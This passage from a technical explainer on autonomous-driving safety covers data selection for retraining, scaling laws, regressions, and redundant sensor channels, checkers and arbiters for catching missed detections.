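| Reweight | Keep the new clips' natural share, repeat them, or raise their weight in the loss | A natural share keeps confidence scores realistic; repetition or weighting gives a few clips enough influence |
| Retrain | Continue from the current model, or start afresh on all the data | Continuing is faster; starting afresh carries less risk of losing old abilities |
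| Compare | One overall score, or a score for each condition | An overall score is quick; separate scores reveal what got worse |
| Release | All vehicles at once, or a few first | A full release spreads the fix sooner; a partial one limits the damage from a bad update |

Labelling is often the largest expense. *Active Learning from Scene Embeddings for End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (2025) describes a method that saves labels by choosing valuable clips and then only the key frames within them, because even a good clip contains many repetitive moments. How developers count the cost also affects which method looks best, since a crowded crossing may contain forty objects to label and an empty road none. *IDEAL-M3D* (2025), a study of camera-based 3D detection, points out that the labelling budget is counted in images for some selection methods and in objects for others, so it compares them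 all by the number of objects.

Reweighting matters because new clips are few. If developers add 60 clips to a million, the new ones make up 0.006% of the training set. Repeating each new clip 50 times raises this to 0.3%, but makes it easier for the model to memorise those scenes.

### Ways of choosing clips

The cheapest signal is the model's own uncertainty. If a detector gives a probability p that a pedestrian is present, the entropy

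H(p) = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p)

is highest, at 1 bit, when p is 0.5. Developers label the images with the highest values. But a detector can be confidently wrong. If it gives a real pedestrian a probability of 1%, the entropy is only 0.08 bits, and the image looks as uninteresting as an empty road.

Developers can use disagreement between models to distinguish uncertainty that more training data may reduce from uncertainty caused by ambiguous images. They train several detectors from different starting values, then subtract the average entropy of the individual predictions from the entropy of the average prediction. If two detectors output probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1, the average is 0.5 and the difference is 0.53 bits. If both output 0.5, the difference is zero; the image is probably ambiguous, and labelling more like it may not help. The method needs several times the computing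 power of a single detector, and it fails when all the detectors make the same mistake, which is likely if they were trained on the same data.

Rarity can be measured without asking whether the model is unsure. Jiang, Najibi and colleagues (2022), in *Improving the Intra-class Long-tail in 3D Detection via Rare Example Mining*, took the numbers with which a Waymo lidar detector represents each detected vehicle internally. A second network learned how densely vehicles fill this feature space. A vehicle x then gets the score

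r = −log p(x)

where p is the estimated density, so vehicles unlike most others score highest. The rarest objects in Waymo's public dataset included a motorcycle beneath a trailer, oversized trucks and a few boxes with wrong labels.

*The Blind Spot of Adaptation* (2026) uses a simpler measure based on word counts. It describes each scene as a list of elements and scores an element higher the fewer images contain it. With 200,000 images, an element found in 100 scores about 7.6 and one found in 180,000 scores about 0.1. The scores are easy to check by hand, but a rare combination of common elements, such as a pedestrian on a motorway, gets a low score.

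Text and image search convert the query and every archived image into lists of numbers and rank the images by similarity to the query. They are the natural choice after a specific failure, because engineers can describe the images they want or use a recording of the failure as the query.

### What a search finds and misses

Suppose 100 clips in an archive of 10 million show a pedestrian with reflective strips on an unlit road. Labelling 10,000 clips at random finds

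10,000 × 100 / 10,000,000 = 0.1

of them on average, so nine times out of ten it finds none. A search that ranks 60 of the 100 among its top 10,000 finds 60. Finding as many at random would take about 6 million labels. The search is 600 times as productive, even though 9,940 of the clips it returns show something else. At a minute per clip, checking them takes 167 hours, or nearly three hours for each useful one.

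Waymo reports a much better yield for broader categories. For *WOD-E2E*, an automatic search reduced 6.39 million miles of driving to 6,888, about 0.1%, and human reviewers kept 30% of that. Waymo concludes that such scenes make up less than 0.03% of driving. This figure covers only the scenes that the search and the reviewers found. The search relied on automatic detections and tracks, so the true share may be higher.

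Searches for specific rare objects do much worse. For *SearchAD*, Embacher, Uhrig and colleagues (2026) had annotators inspect 423,798 images from eleven driving datasets for 90 rare categories, such as wheelchairs, deer and open car bonnets. This took eight months, but the benchmark therefore includes objects that a search would overlook. The best model without special training had a mean average precision of 14.3% with text queries and 8.3% with example images. For an object that appears in K images, the top K results of the model's text search included 17.9% of those images on average. Further training on the benchmark's labels raised another model's score from 9.1% to 12.1%.

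A query for medical staff wrongly returned ambulances, a query for open bonnets returned cars with open boots and doors, and dirty windscreens were mistaken for fog. Small objects were also difficult, though models that accept large images did better on them.

The 40 clips missing from the example above are therefore probably not a random sample. If the search model doesn't represent reflective strips as part of a person, it will return clips of pedestrians whose bodies are visible and miss those where only a few bright lines show. The detector is likely to miss these pedestrians too. Jiang and colleagues' rarity score has a similar gap, since it applies only to objects the detector has already found. If developers also use the same search to build their test set, the retrained model may appear fixed when it has improved only on the easier cases.

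Two different searches can give an idea of what is missing. If one finds 60 cases, another finds 50 and 30 appear in both, the estimated total is

60 × 50 / 30 = 100

so about 20 cases remain that neither has found. This assumes that the searches miss cases independently. If both have the same blind spot, the overlap is too large and the estimate too low. A more direct check is to hide recordings of known failures in the archive and count how many the search returns.

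### Selection experiments with detectors

NVIDIA tested selection on a large scale in 2020. Haussmann, Fenzi and colleagues (2020), in *Scalable Active Learning for Object Detection*, started with 100,000 labelled images and repeatedly added 200,000, chosen either at random or by disagreement among six detectors. Their score is a mean average precision over several object sizes:

| Training images | Random | Disagreement | Disagreement, with repeats allowed |
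|---|---|---|---|
| 300,000 | 67.7 | 70.9 | 70.8 |
| 500,000 | 68.5 | 70.5 | 71.9 |
| 700,000 | 69.2 | 69.5 | 73.2 |

Training on all 850,000 images gave only 69.0, less than the best selection of 300,000. In the last column, the method could choose images that were already in the training set. The final model there was trained on only 402,000 different images, many of them more than once. Without repeats, the advantage over random selection nearly disappeared by the last round, when most of the pool was in use, so much of the later gain came from giving difficult images more weight. The selected images also contained more objects. In a related comparison, selecting by disagreement gave images with 29% more boxes than random selection, so the same number of images required more labelling.

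Haussmann and colleagues then compared their method with human experts, a tougher baseline than random selection. The method and the experts each chose 19,000 night images to improve the detection of pedestrians and cyclists, and the method chose from a pool of 2 million. On test images from both selections, the method's choice raised the score for bicycles by 5.9% and the experts' choice raised it by 1.4%. Part of this fourfold advantage is due to the test set, half of which came from the method's own selection. On the experts' test images alone, the gains for bicycles were 3.2% and 2.3%, and the gains for pedestrians were practically equal.

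Waymo's study adds a distinction between rare and hard. Jiang and colleagues began with 10% of the training data labelled and added about 3% of the remaining vehicle tracks (one track is one vehicle followed through a recording). They used vehicles longer than 7 metres as a stand-in for rare ones:

| How the extra 3% was chosen | Average precision, all vehicles | Average precision, large vehicles |
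|---|---|---|
| Random | 0.873 | 0.355 |
| Largest detected boxes | 0.865 | 0.498 |
| Vehicles the detector gets wrong | 0.865 | 0.341 |
| Rarity in feature space | 0.882 | 0.483 |

Selecting examples the detector got wrong worked no better than random selection, even though the researchers used the true labels to find them. Many of these vehicles were far away or mostly hidden, and more examples cannot supply lidar points that the sensor never received. Selecting by rarity improved detection both overall and for large vehicles. Selecting the largest boxes worked slightly better for large vehicles, but its overall results were worse than those of random selection. Using stronger offline software to label the remaining vehicles raised the two scores to 0.906 and 0.533.

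In another version, Jiang and colleagues removed hard cases with a simple filter that kept only vehicles within 50 metres that had more than 200 lidar points. This also increased the share of rare vehicles. But a 50-metre limit would discard pedestrians at the distances where the shuttle described earlier needs to improve.

### Selection experiments with planners

Planner data can help one kind of behaviour and harm another. More curvy roads, for instance, might improve lane keeping and reduce comfort. Dimlioglu, Chang and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling-Aware Data Selection for End-to-End Autonomous Driving Systems*, therefore divide the archive into groups, here by city, and make small trial runs to estimate how much each group would improve an overall driving score. They fit the gain from n clips with

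ΔU = a(1 − e^(−n/τ))

where a is the most the group can add and τ describes how slowly its benefit runs out. Their method, MOSAIC, always takes the next clip from the group with the largest expected gain. It drew first on Boston and Singapore, then on Pittsburgh, and turned to Las Vegas only when the others had little left to offer.

The planner started with 1,000 clips of ten seconds and a score of 72.0 out of 100. The score is an extended version of NAVSIM's:

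| Selection | 250 clips added | 1,000 added | 4,000 added |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 72.8 | 75.8 | 80.4 |
| Uncertainty | 70.8 | 71.1 | 73.5 |
| Diversity | 76.3 | 80.5 | 83.6 |
| MOSAIC | 77.4 | 81.7 | 84.3 |

MOSAIC needed about 80% fewer clips than random selection to reach the same score. But at 4,000 clips, choosing clips that differed from one another achieved most of MOSAIC's improvement without any trial runs. Selecting clips by uncertainty did worse than random selection, and after training on the first 1,000 of them the planner scored lower than it had at the start. A planner is probably uncertain where several manoeuvres are reasonable, and more recordings do not make one of them correct.

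MOSAIC also ranks clips by the planner's driving score on each. This score depends on where other road users and the road edges are, so the archive needs at least automatic labels before the clips can be ranked. The method therefore saves training time more than labelling. The gains were shown only in a test in which the car never has to recover from its own errors.

### Generated scenes

If the archive contains too few examples, developers can create more. A conventional simulator gives them full control and exact labels, but it can show only what its builders included. For *Agent-driven Long-tail Simulation for Autonomous Driving* (2026), annotators listed about 80 types of rare scene and had to drop nearly 30, mostly those that depend on appearance, such as snow-covered roads, potholes and small debris. The remaining types concern how road users behave, so they can be used to train a planner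 but do little to improve a camera detector that misses debris.

A driving world model is a network trained on recorded video that generates what the cameras would record next, given the present scene and the car's actions. It can produce snow without anyone programming it. However, it learned from the same kind of recordings in which the needed condition is rare, so it may generate a plausible overturned trailer that lacks whatever confuses the detector. The generated views from different cameras must also agree, or the model being retrained will learn from scenes that cannot exist.

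Developers can estimate how much of a gain carries over to real conditions by dividing the improvement on real test images by the improvement on generated ones. Suppose retraining on generated rain lowers the miss rate from 20% to 5% in generated rain and from 20% to 14% in real rain. The improvement is 15 percentage points in generated rain but only 6 in real rain, so 40% of the gain carries over.

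Measurements of this kind are scarce. In a related experiment, Xu's night-time study described earlier, artificial images partly made up for missing real ones but added almost nothing once real ones were plentiful.

For planners, *OpenLongTail* (2026) directly compares real recordings of rare events with generated multi-camera versions as data for retraining driving models. Before retraining, the model Alpamayo R1 collided in 58.8% of the test events. The design is good, but the tests run in a simulator, so they can't show how much of an improvement would carry over to a road. Collision rates such as 71.4%, 50% and 33.3% also suggest that each category has only a handful of events.

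### Reinforcement learning on hard scenes

Adding more recordings of good driving gives the planner few mistakes to learn from. In reinforcement learning, the planner drives in a simulator and learns from the results of its own errors. It receives a reward for progress and a penalty for collisions, and changes its behaviour to collect more reward.

In *Imitation Is Not Enough* (2022), Waymo combined imitation with reinforcement learning that used simple rewards. Waymo trained the planner on more than 100,000 miles of city driving and sorted the test scenarios by how likely a collision was. Imitation alone performed well in the easy scenarios. Adding reinforcement learning reduced failures by more than 38% in the hardest ones.

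Newer work applies the method to large reasoning models and selects the training scenes more carefully. *FactorDrive* (2026) first runs its planner on the whole training set and keeps the scenes where the planner does badly. On NAVSIM, the planner scored zero on 48.0% of the selected scenes and between 0.7 and 0.8, close to passing, on another 17.8%. *FactorDrive* then trains the planner on these scenes with a variant of group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), in which the planner proposes several paths for a scene and learns to favour those that score above the group's average.

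This is why the choice of scenes matters. If one of eight paths scores 0.8 and the others score zero, the average is 0.1 and the planner learns to prefer the good path. If all eight score zero, or all eight are perfect, ordinary GRPO learns nothing from the scene because the scores are all the same. The most useful scenes are those the planner sometimes gets right. For scenes where every path fails, the planner first needs a demonstration or a wider search.

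Reinforcement learning also has limits that more training will not remove. The planner adapts to the simulated traffic, so if simulated drivers always brake in time, it may learn to cut in front of them. It also adapts to mistakes in the reward, such as a larger penalty for two spells of slow driving than for hitting a pedestrian. Training the planner cannot correct a detector that misses a pedestrian.

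### Will more data be enough?

People who expect more data to be enough can cite *Scaling Laws of Motion Forecasting and Planning*, a Waymo study by Baniodeh, Goel and colleagues (2025). The researchers trained 84 models of different sizes on 447,000 hours of human driving. The models predict the movements of several road users at once, using object positions and maps instead of camera images. With ten times as much computation, the best strategy was to make the model about 4.3 times as large and use 2.8 times as many examples.

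After a short adaptation to planning, larger models also failed less often in closed-loop tests. A failure meant causing a collision or making much more or much less progress than the human driver, so the result partly measures similarity to human driving. Baniodeh and colleagues also found that recordings of other vehicles were a cheap source of extra examples. Ten miles of other vehicles' driving were as useful for training as two to three miles of the car's own driving, though the same sensors had recorded both.

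NVIDIA's results are much less encouraging. *Data Scaling Laws for End-to-End Autonomous Driving* trained a camera-based planner on 16 to 8,192 hours and fitted its open-loop error with

y = 0.543 + 1.358 x^(−0.396)

where x is the number of hours and y the error relative to the highest one measured. Lowering the error at 8,192 hours by another 1% would take about 4,000 more hours. A 3% reduction would take 29,000 and a 5% reduction 273,000. Since the curve never falls below 0.543, even unlimited data would reduce the error by less than 7%. These forecasts are probably too optimistic. When NVIDIA fitted the curve to smaller datasets, it predicted that 4,793 hours would be enough for an error that actually took 8,192.

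The floor depends on the model, however. A larger image network reached the same error with about 3,000 hours. The closed-loop results, which stopped improving after 256 hours, may partly reflect the planner's design. NVIDIA's planner outputs a single path, while Waymo's samples 128 and chooses one that is close to the others and makes progress. *What Matters for Scalable and Robust Learning in End-to-End Driving Planners?* (2026) compared the two approaches in closed loop. A planner with a single output improved more slowly after about 8,000 training scenes, while one that generates paths from a learned distribution kept improving up to the largest dataset. In *What Probing Reveals about Autonomous Driving*, imitation levelled off at around 20,000 short scenes.

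The argument against relying on volume is that rare conditions form a long tail, in which each is rare but there are very many of them. Suppose a model needs 100 examples of a condition to handle it, and the conditions fall into these groups:

| Number of conditions | Each occurs once per | All of them together occur once per |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10,000 km | 1,000 km |
| 100 | 100,000 km | 1,000 km |
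| 1,000 | 1 million km | 1,000 km |
| 10,000 | 10 million km | 1,000 km |

With 10 million kilometres of data, the model has enough examples for the first two groups but still encounters an unfamiliar condition every 500 kilometres. Ten times the data only doubles that distance. If each group contained 10 conditions, the model would encounter an unfamiliar one about every 91,000 kilometres with the same data, and every million kilometres with ten times as much.

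The disagreement is therefore about how many rare conditions there are and how well a model generalises to them. A planner that has learned to stop for obstacles may stop for a sofa even if its training data contained none, in which case it does not need 100 training examples of sofas.

The published curves cannot settle this because they show averages. In NVIDIA's data, 91.8% of driving was lane keeping and only 5.2% was turning. With 8,192 hours of training data, the average error at the end of a three-second path was 0.88 metres for lane keeping and 1.73 metres for turns, but the overall average was 0.91 metres. Conditions that occur once in a million kilometres have no visible effect on such a curve. Waymo's curves also level off towards a constant. Baniodeh and colleagues do not know whether this is because traffic is unpredictable or because their examples overlap and their inputs are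 limited. They also warn that they tested too small a range of computation to establish a law for driving performance.

The curves do support using larger models and targeted data over collecting more data from ordinary driving. *Data Scaling Laws for Imitation Learning-Based End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (2024), a study with about 30,000 hours of recordings, had already stressed the value of adding data for particular situations. The curves are not evidence that more data alone will make the remaining rare failures acceptably infrequent.

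### When a fix makes something else worse

A regression is a loss of performance that comes with an update. It happens because a network uses the same parameters for all conditions. Training on night scenes changes those parameters to reduce errors at night, and unless the training set also includes daytime scenes, nothing counteracts a change that harms daytime detection.

Even small regressions can matter. In the last round of Haussmann and colleagues' experiment, selection with repeats scored higher than random choice on bicycles (65.3 against 56.5) but slightly lower on cars (91.9 against 92.3). Most developers would accept this trade-off, but only after checking which cars the detector now misses.

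The usual protection against forgetting is replay, which mixes old examples into the new training data. Developers training a detector on 20,000 new night-time images, for example, might add 20,000 old ones. Choosing the old images at random protects performance in common conditions better than in rare ones. Suppose the old set contains a million images, 200 of which show wheelchair users. A random 20,000 will include about four of these, and the detector may lose an ability it gained from an earlier fix. Developers can instead keep all 200 and choose the other 19,800 at random, without increasing the total number of images.

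Retraining from scratch on all the data keeps the old examples but can still cause regressions, because the new clips change the balance between conditions and each training run produces a slightly different model. Replay can use only the recordings that developers kept. If they deleted old recordings to save storage, or changed the cameras so that old images no longer resemble new ones, they also need new examples of the old conditions.

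Before releasing a retrained detector, engineers should count both the objects it newly detects and those it newly misses. If the old detector missed 200 pedestrians in a test set and the new one misses 150, the update may have fixed 80 misses and introduced 30 new ones. Engineers should look at those 30 individually. If they share no pattern, they may be due to chance variation between training runs. If 20 of them are children at the kerb, the developers should take this new failure back to the start of the loop and have a reason to hold the update, even though it misses fewer pedestrians overall.

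## Combining diverse channels and checking planned trajectories

Retraining does not remove every missed detection, so developers also give the vehicle ways to catch those that remain. Suppose a car drives at 15 m/s (54 km/h) in fog towards a cyclist riding in the same lane at 5 m/s, and the camera network does not detect the cyclist. Whether the car brakes then depends on its other sensors and how they are connected to the planner.

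A car on the road has no ground-truth labels to check its perception against, so it can only compare one channel with another. Hanselaar, Silvas and colleagues (2023), in *The Safety Shell*, point out that this works only if the channels differ. Comparing two identical channels can reveal a computer fault, but not a cyclist that both fail to detect. Even when the channels differ, a disagreement does not show which one is wrong.

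### Sensor fusion

The most common design combines camera, radar and lidar data into one list of objects for a single planner. In the example, the radar receives an echo from the bicycle. If the fusion software accepts objects that only the radar detects, it adds the cyclist to the list and the planner brakes. If the software requires the camera to confirm each echo, so that the car does not brake for every metal sign, it discards the echo and no other part of the car corrects the error.

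Fusion can lose an object that one of its inputs contained. *Detecting Multi-Sensor Fusion Errors in Advanced Driver-Assistance Systems* (2021) looked for such errors in openpilot, an open-source driver-assistance system. It reports that in the dangerous situations the study found, openpilot's own model had detected the vehicles ahead. The forward collision warning, which should have been the last safeguard, did not go off in any of these situations.

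Developers can also feed all the sensors into one network and train it to combine them. In *Navigating The Path to Autonomous Mobility*, Shashua and Shalev-Schwartz, who lead the driving-systems company Mobileye, argue that this can leave a sensor unused. Their proof uses an artificial example with three sensors that have the same small error rate ε and make independent errors. The camera is much harder to learn from than the radar and lidar. Training the sensors separately and taking a majority vote reduces the error rate to the order of ε². A single network soon reaches ε by relying on an easy sensor, then stays there for about 1/ε times as long as the camera alone would take to learn. If ε is 1 in 1,000, only about one training example in a thousand still pushes the network towards using the camera. The proof shows that the problem can occur, but not how often it affects real driving networks.

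### Separate channels with different sensors

Mobileye's alternative, True Redundancy, separates the sensors into two channels, one using only cameras and the other only radar and lidar. Mobileye's *Autonomous-Vehicle Safety Demands True Redundancy* (2020) describes how each channel builds its own complete view of the scene and applies its own safety check. Mobileye ran one test fleet on cameras alone and another on radar and lidar alone before it built prototypes that combine the two channels.

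In this design, the radar–lidar channel detects the cyclist as an object in the lane, whatever the camera channel reports. The car then brakes if a warning from one channel is enough to trigger braking.

The two channels cannot compensate for all of each other's errors. Radar and lidar do not detect the colour of a traffic light, for example, so if the camera channel mistakes a red light for green, the other channel can only detect the resulting hazards, such as a car crossing ahead.

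### A planner, a checker and a fallback

A cheaper design has one full planner and a simpler checker. The planner proposes a trajectory, the checker tests it against safety rules, and a fallback, which often only brakes, takes over if the trajectory fails. The main advantage is that engineers can analyse a short set of rules completely, which they cannot do with a neural-network planner.

Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS) is one such set of rules. Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua (2017), in *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars*, built it from five common-sense principles, such as not hitting anyone from behind and not cutting in recklessly. For a car that follows another road user in the same direction, the minimum distance is

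d = vρ + aρ²/2 + (v + aρ)²/(2b) − u²/(2B)

or zero if the result is negative. The symbols are:

- v: the speed of the car behind
- u: the speed of the road user in front
- ρ: the response time of the car behind
- a: the most that the car behind might accelerate during the response time
- b: the least braking that it will apply afterwards
- B: the hardest braking that it expects from the road user in front

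With a response time of 0.5 seconds, a = 2 m/s², b = 4 m/s² and B = 5 m/s², the first two terms come to 7.75 metres, which the car covers before it starts to brake. In the worst case, it is then moving at 16 m/s and needs another 32 metres to stop. The cyclist covers 2.5 metres while braking, so the minimum distance between them is 7.75 + 32 − 2.5 = 37.25 metres.

The guarantee depends on these assumptions. If the car keeps the distance and brakes as required whenever the gap becomes too small, it cannot hit the cyclist from behind unless the cyclist brakes harder than B or rolls backwards. *Slow Down, Move Over* (2023) gives a separate formal proof for the same-direction case. Nobody can derive the parameters from mathematics. With b = 8 m/s², the distance falls to about 21 metres, which would be reckless on a wet road. Assuming that the vehicle in front can brake without limit would mean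 treating all traffic ahead as stationary, and Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues consider normal driving impossible under that assumption. They want regulators to help set the parameters.

### Why a checker cannot protect a missing cyclist

Now suppose that the cyclist is 25 metres ahead and a van is 100 metres ahead, driving at 15 m/s. The checker uses the same object list as the planner, and that list contains only the van. If the van can brake at up to 8 m/s², the minimum distance to it is about 26 metres, so the checker passes the trajectory. The car is 12 metres too close to the cyclist, but the checker cannot calculate this because the list doesn't include the cyclist's speed or distance.

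RSS requires the car to allow for road users that may be hidden from view, such as a vehicle behind a building or a child behind a parked car, moving at any reasonable speed. This rule does not help with the missed cyclist, because the software has marked that part of the road as visible and empty.

Late detection can be almost as bad. If the camera detects the cyclist only at 10 metres, when the car is closing at 10 m/s, the gap shrinks by 5 metres during the response time. Braking at 8 m/s², the car needs another 6.25 metres to match the cyclist's speed but has only 5, so it hits the cyclist at a relative speed of about 4.5 m/s.

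The remedy is to give the checker its own view of the scene, for example from radar. The radar view then contains the cyclist, so the checker rejects the trajectory and the fallback brakes. The checker's view is often simpler than the planner's, which makes it easier to trust but less detailed. The fallback also usually ends the trip by stopping in the lane, which Hanselaar and colleagues note is not safe on a motorway or a railway crossing.

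A variant avoids many of these stops by letting the planner use only the space that both views show as free. The planner then has to account for the cyclist detected by the radar from the start, so the car can slow down smoothly behind the bicycle. The planner also has to account for every object that the radar reports by mistake, which makes the car drive more cautiously.

### Choosing between complete driving systems

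The Safety Shell, which Hanselaar and colleagues propose, runs two or more complete channels side by side, each with its own view and its own planner. An arbiter tests every plan against every view, which makes four tests for two channels and nine for three. For each plan, it calculates how long the car could follow it before only an emergency manoeuvre would avoid an unacceptable risk. It then chooses as follows:

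1. It prefers the channel that usually drives best, as long as that channel's plan is safe.
2. If the plan becomes dangerous, it gives the channel a short time to correct itself, then switches to another channel with a safe plan.
3. If no channel has a safe plan and the time has almost run out, it brakes hard.

The waiting time is a compromise between braking comfortably and avoiding needless switching. From 20 m/s, stopping takes 57 metres at a moderate 3.5 m/s² and 25 metres at 8 m/s². At that speed the car covers the 32-metre difference in 1.6 seconds, so a channel must take over at least 1.6 seconds before the last moment for an emergency stop if it is to brake moderately.

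In one simulated run, the preferred channel placed a pedestrian too far from the road, while the second channel placed them correctly. The arbiter kept the preferred channel with 1.6 seconds remaining, then switched one step later, at 1.5 seconds, to the second channel, which continued the trip safely. The arbiter would treat the cyclist the same way. The second channel detects the miss because its view contains the cyclist, and it then also drives the car.

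Hanselaar and colleagues compared the designs in a simulator at speeds of 29 to 90 km/h. In the tests below, the affected channels never detected a pedestrian in the lane or an oncoming vehicle at a junction:

| Design | Crashes, one channel affected | Trips completed | Crashes, two channels affected | Trips completed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single channel | 100% | 0% | 100% | 0% |
| Checker with its own view, simple fallback | 0% | 0% | 100% | 0% |
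| Planner limited to space free in both views | 0% | 100% | 100% | 0% |
| RSS limits based on three views | 0% | 50% | 0% | 50% |
| Safety Shell, two channels | 0% | 100% | 100% | 0% |
| Safety Shell, three channels | 0% | 100% | 0% | 100% |

The crash figures follow almost directly from the set-up, because the researchers decided which channels would miss the object and gave every unaffected view perfect knowledge of its surroundings for the next three seconds. The figures for completed trips are more informative. The RSS design had only one planner, so it stopped behind the pedestrian and stayed there, while the Safety Shell could use another planner to drive around the pedestrian.

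Channels can compensate for each other's errors. In another test, one channel missed a pedestrian and the other missed a car in the next lane, but each detected what the other had missed. Every design with at least two views avoided a crash.

### Daruma and the three-channel simulation

Fu and colleagues propose a more general design called Daruma. It also checks each channel's plan against what the other channels perceive. Developers can do this by looking for geometric overlaps, calculating risks or using a trained network. Daruma combines the result with ordinary fault monitoring to give each channel a safety score, and an arbiter chooses a channel based on these scores and other criteria such as comfort. In the example of the missed cyclist, any channel that detects the bicycle lowers the camera channel's score, and the car switches to a safer plan.

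Daruma helps only if the channels fail at different times. Fu and colleagues suspected that they do, because companies' disengagement reports described different kinds of error. They tested this in a simulator with three real driving systems, using ten scenes with random cross traffic and one with a single vehicle ahead. They found 42 output insufficiencies:

| System | Intended for | Sensor that detected objects | Missed objects | Other errors | Total |
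|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Apollo 5.0 | City streets | Lidar | 2 | 7 | 9 |
| Autoware.Auto | Parking | Lidar | 4 | 5 | 9 |
| openpilot | Motorways | Camera | 17 | 7 | 24 |

Apollo was the most capable system overall, but it detected one fast-moving cyclist only after the bicycle had crossed the car's path. Autoware.Auto, software for a parking demonstration, tracked the same cyclist from the moment the bicycle reached the junction. Both systems relied on lidar in this set-up, so the difference probably came from the software, not the type of sensor. In another scene, Apollo overestimated the size of the vehicle ahead, while Autoware.Auto estimated it correctly.

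Fu and colleagues give a third case, in which Apollo wrongly predicted that an oncoming truck would turn across the car's path. This case is weaker evidence because Apollo was the only system that displayed its predictions, so the other two may also have predicted the truck's path incorrectly.

The experiment supports the idea behind Daruma but did not test Daruma, because no arbiter chose between the channels. The tests were open loop, with a script driving the car, so nobody knows whether Apollo would have hit the cyclist. The systems ran one after another through identical traffic, always in clear weather and with every traffic light green. The counts are for each system separately, so they don't show how often two systems missed the same object, which is the number that matters most for safety.

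### When channels fail together

Shashua compares two separate channels to carrying an iPhone and an Android phone. In *The Challenge of Supporting AV at Scale*, published by the Edge AI and Vision Alliance, he argues that the probability of both phones crashing at once is in all likelihood the product of their separate probabilities. This holds only if no shared cause makes both fail. Two phones in the same wet pocket may well fail together, and so can two channels in fog.

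Suppose each of two channels misses 1 object in 100 in fog and none in clear air, and there is fog 1% of the time. Each channel then misses 1 object in 10,000 overall. Multiplying these rates suggests that both miss the same object once in 100 million. But in fog, both miss it once in 10,000 even if their errors there are unrelated, and fog accounts for 1% of objects. The true rate is therefore

0.01 × 0.01 × 0.01 = 1 in 1 million

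which is 100 times the product of the overall rates.

Eckhardt and Lee described this effect in 1985 for computer programs that separate teams write to the same specification. Some inputs are harder than others for every team. If θ is the probability that a newly written program fails on a given input, and E is the average over all inputs, two independently written programs both fail with probability

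E[θ²] = (E[θ])² + Var(θ)

The variance, Var(θ), measures how much difficulty differs between inputs. It is never negative, so joint failures are at least as frequent as the product, (E[θ])², and equally frequent only if every input is equally hard. In the fog example, (E[θ])² is 1 in 100 million, which is 1% of the joint miss rate, and the variance accounts for the other 99%.

Littlewood and Miller extended the model in 1989 to teams that use different methods, so that an input can be hard for one and easy for the other. With difficulties θ and φ, the joint failure probability is

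E[θφ] = E[θ]E[φ] + Cov(θ, φ)

The covariance, Cov(θ, φ), is positive if both methods tend to fail on the same inputs, but it can also be zero or negative, which is the mathematical case for using different sensors. A second camera network tends to fail in the same fog as the first. Radar fails mostly in other conditions, such as among metal objects. If fog and metal clutter rarely occur together, joint misses can be even rarer than the product of the individual miss rates.

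Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues allow joint errors to be up to c times as frequent as they would be if the subsystems were independent. They show that three subsystems under a majority vote then make a dangerous mistake with a probability of at most 6cp², where p is the limit on each subsystem's rate of misses and on its rate of false alarms. Their target is one such mistake in a billion hours. If c is 1, each subsystem may make each kind of error about once in 77,000 hours. If c is 100, as in the fog example, the limit falls to about once in 775,000 hours, and developers need ten times as much test data for each subsystem.

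They defend a low c on physical grounds. Fog may make a camera miss an object, whereas it tends to make a lidar raise false alarms by reporting reflections from droplets, known as ghosts. These two errors do not produce a joint miss. The argument is plausible but leaves out other shared causes. Distant objects are harder for most sensors to detect, and a parked van can half hide a cyclist from every sensor on the car.

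### Measuring the overlap

Measurements would be better than arguments, but they are scarce. Hanselaar and colleagues knew of no method for assessing how different two channels are, or how much their unknown insufficiencies are likely to overlap. For known objects, the calculation itself is simple. If developers run both channels past N labelled objects,

c = N × (objects both miss) / (objects the first misses × objects the second misses)

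Suppose there are 100,000 labelled cyclists. The camera channel misses 500 and the radar–lidar channel misses 400, including 40 that the camera channel also misses. If the misses were independent, we would expect 2 joint misses, so c is 40/2 = 20.

The same test constrains c only loosely when both channels are very good. If each misses only 10 of the 100,000, independence predicts 0.001 joint misses. Finding none is still compatible with an expected number of up to about 3, at 95% confidence, so c could be as high as 3,000. The estimate of c will also be too low if annotators work from the same camera and lidar recordings and therefore overlook the cyclists that both channels missed, as they may.

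Developers can find more joint misses in the same amount of data by testing where they expect a shared cause. In the fog example, they would find one joint miss per million ordinary objects but one per 10,000 objects in fog, so foggy recordings are 100 times as informative. This works only for shared causes they have thought of.

These difficulties weaken the claim that separate channels need far less validation data. Mobileye's *True Redundancy* estimates that separate channels require tens of thousands of hours of data, compared with hundreds of millions for early sensor fusion. The smaller amount can show that each channel is good, but it is sufficient only if the channels rarely fail together, which it cannot also show. In March 2026 the certification body TÜV SÜD recommended Mobileye's safety management system for Level 4, according to Mobileye (2026), but a review of how a company manages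 safety does not measure joint failures.

### Cameras alone

The dispute over camera-only driving is largely about the value of a second kind of sensor. Tesla relies on cameras and an end-to-end model. SlashGear's *Watch the video Mobileye says casts doubt on every other autonomous car* reports that Tesla's chief executive, Elon Musk, has dismissed lidar as unnecessary and too expensive. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues list the advantages of cameras as high resolution, low price and the ability to register texture, which a car needs to read lane markings and traffic lights. They also list two weaknesses: distance is hard to estimate from a flat image, and low sun and bad weather degrade the image.

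Each added sensor brings its own errors and disagreements that software has to resolve, which is a further argument for using cameras alone. The openpilot errors show that this problem is real, but they are a reason to combine sensors better. A car with only one type of sensor avoids such disagreements but loses the chance to discover that the sensor is wrong.

According to SlashGear, Mobileye considers cameras essential but insufficient. Mobileye says on its website that camera-only systems are more affordable but have more difficulty reaching a long time between failures, while lidar-centred systems such as Waymo's are hard to sell widely because of their cost. Mobileye has a commercial interest in this conclusion because it sells a combination of the two. Shashua and Shalev-Schwartz compare Waymo, Tesla and Mobileye but leave the time between failures undetermined for all three.

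Camera-only cars can still have diverse software. The case of Apollo and Autoware.Auto suggests that two programs using the same type of sensor can miss different objects. A second camera network might therefore detect a cyclist the first one missed, but not if fog or glare completely hid the cyclist from the camera. NHTSA's investigation of Tesla's FSD, described at the beginning, concerns crashes in such conditions. It does not settle the dispute, because a list of crashes does not provide a crash rate to compare with that of cars that also have radar or lidar.

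The developer of a camera-only system could test whether cameras are enough for its own ODD by fitting lidar and radar to a few test cars, driving them in all the conditions that the ODD permits, and counting the objects that the cameras missed and the other sensors found. If the cameras miss too many objects in fog, the developer can add a sensor or stop operating in fog.

### False alarms and voting

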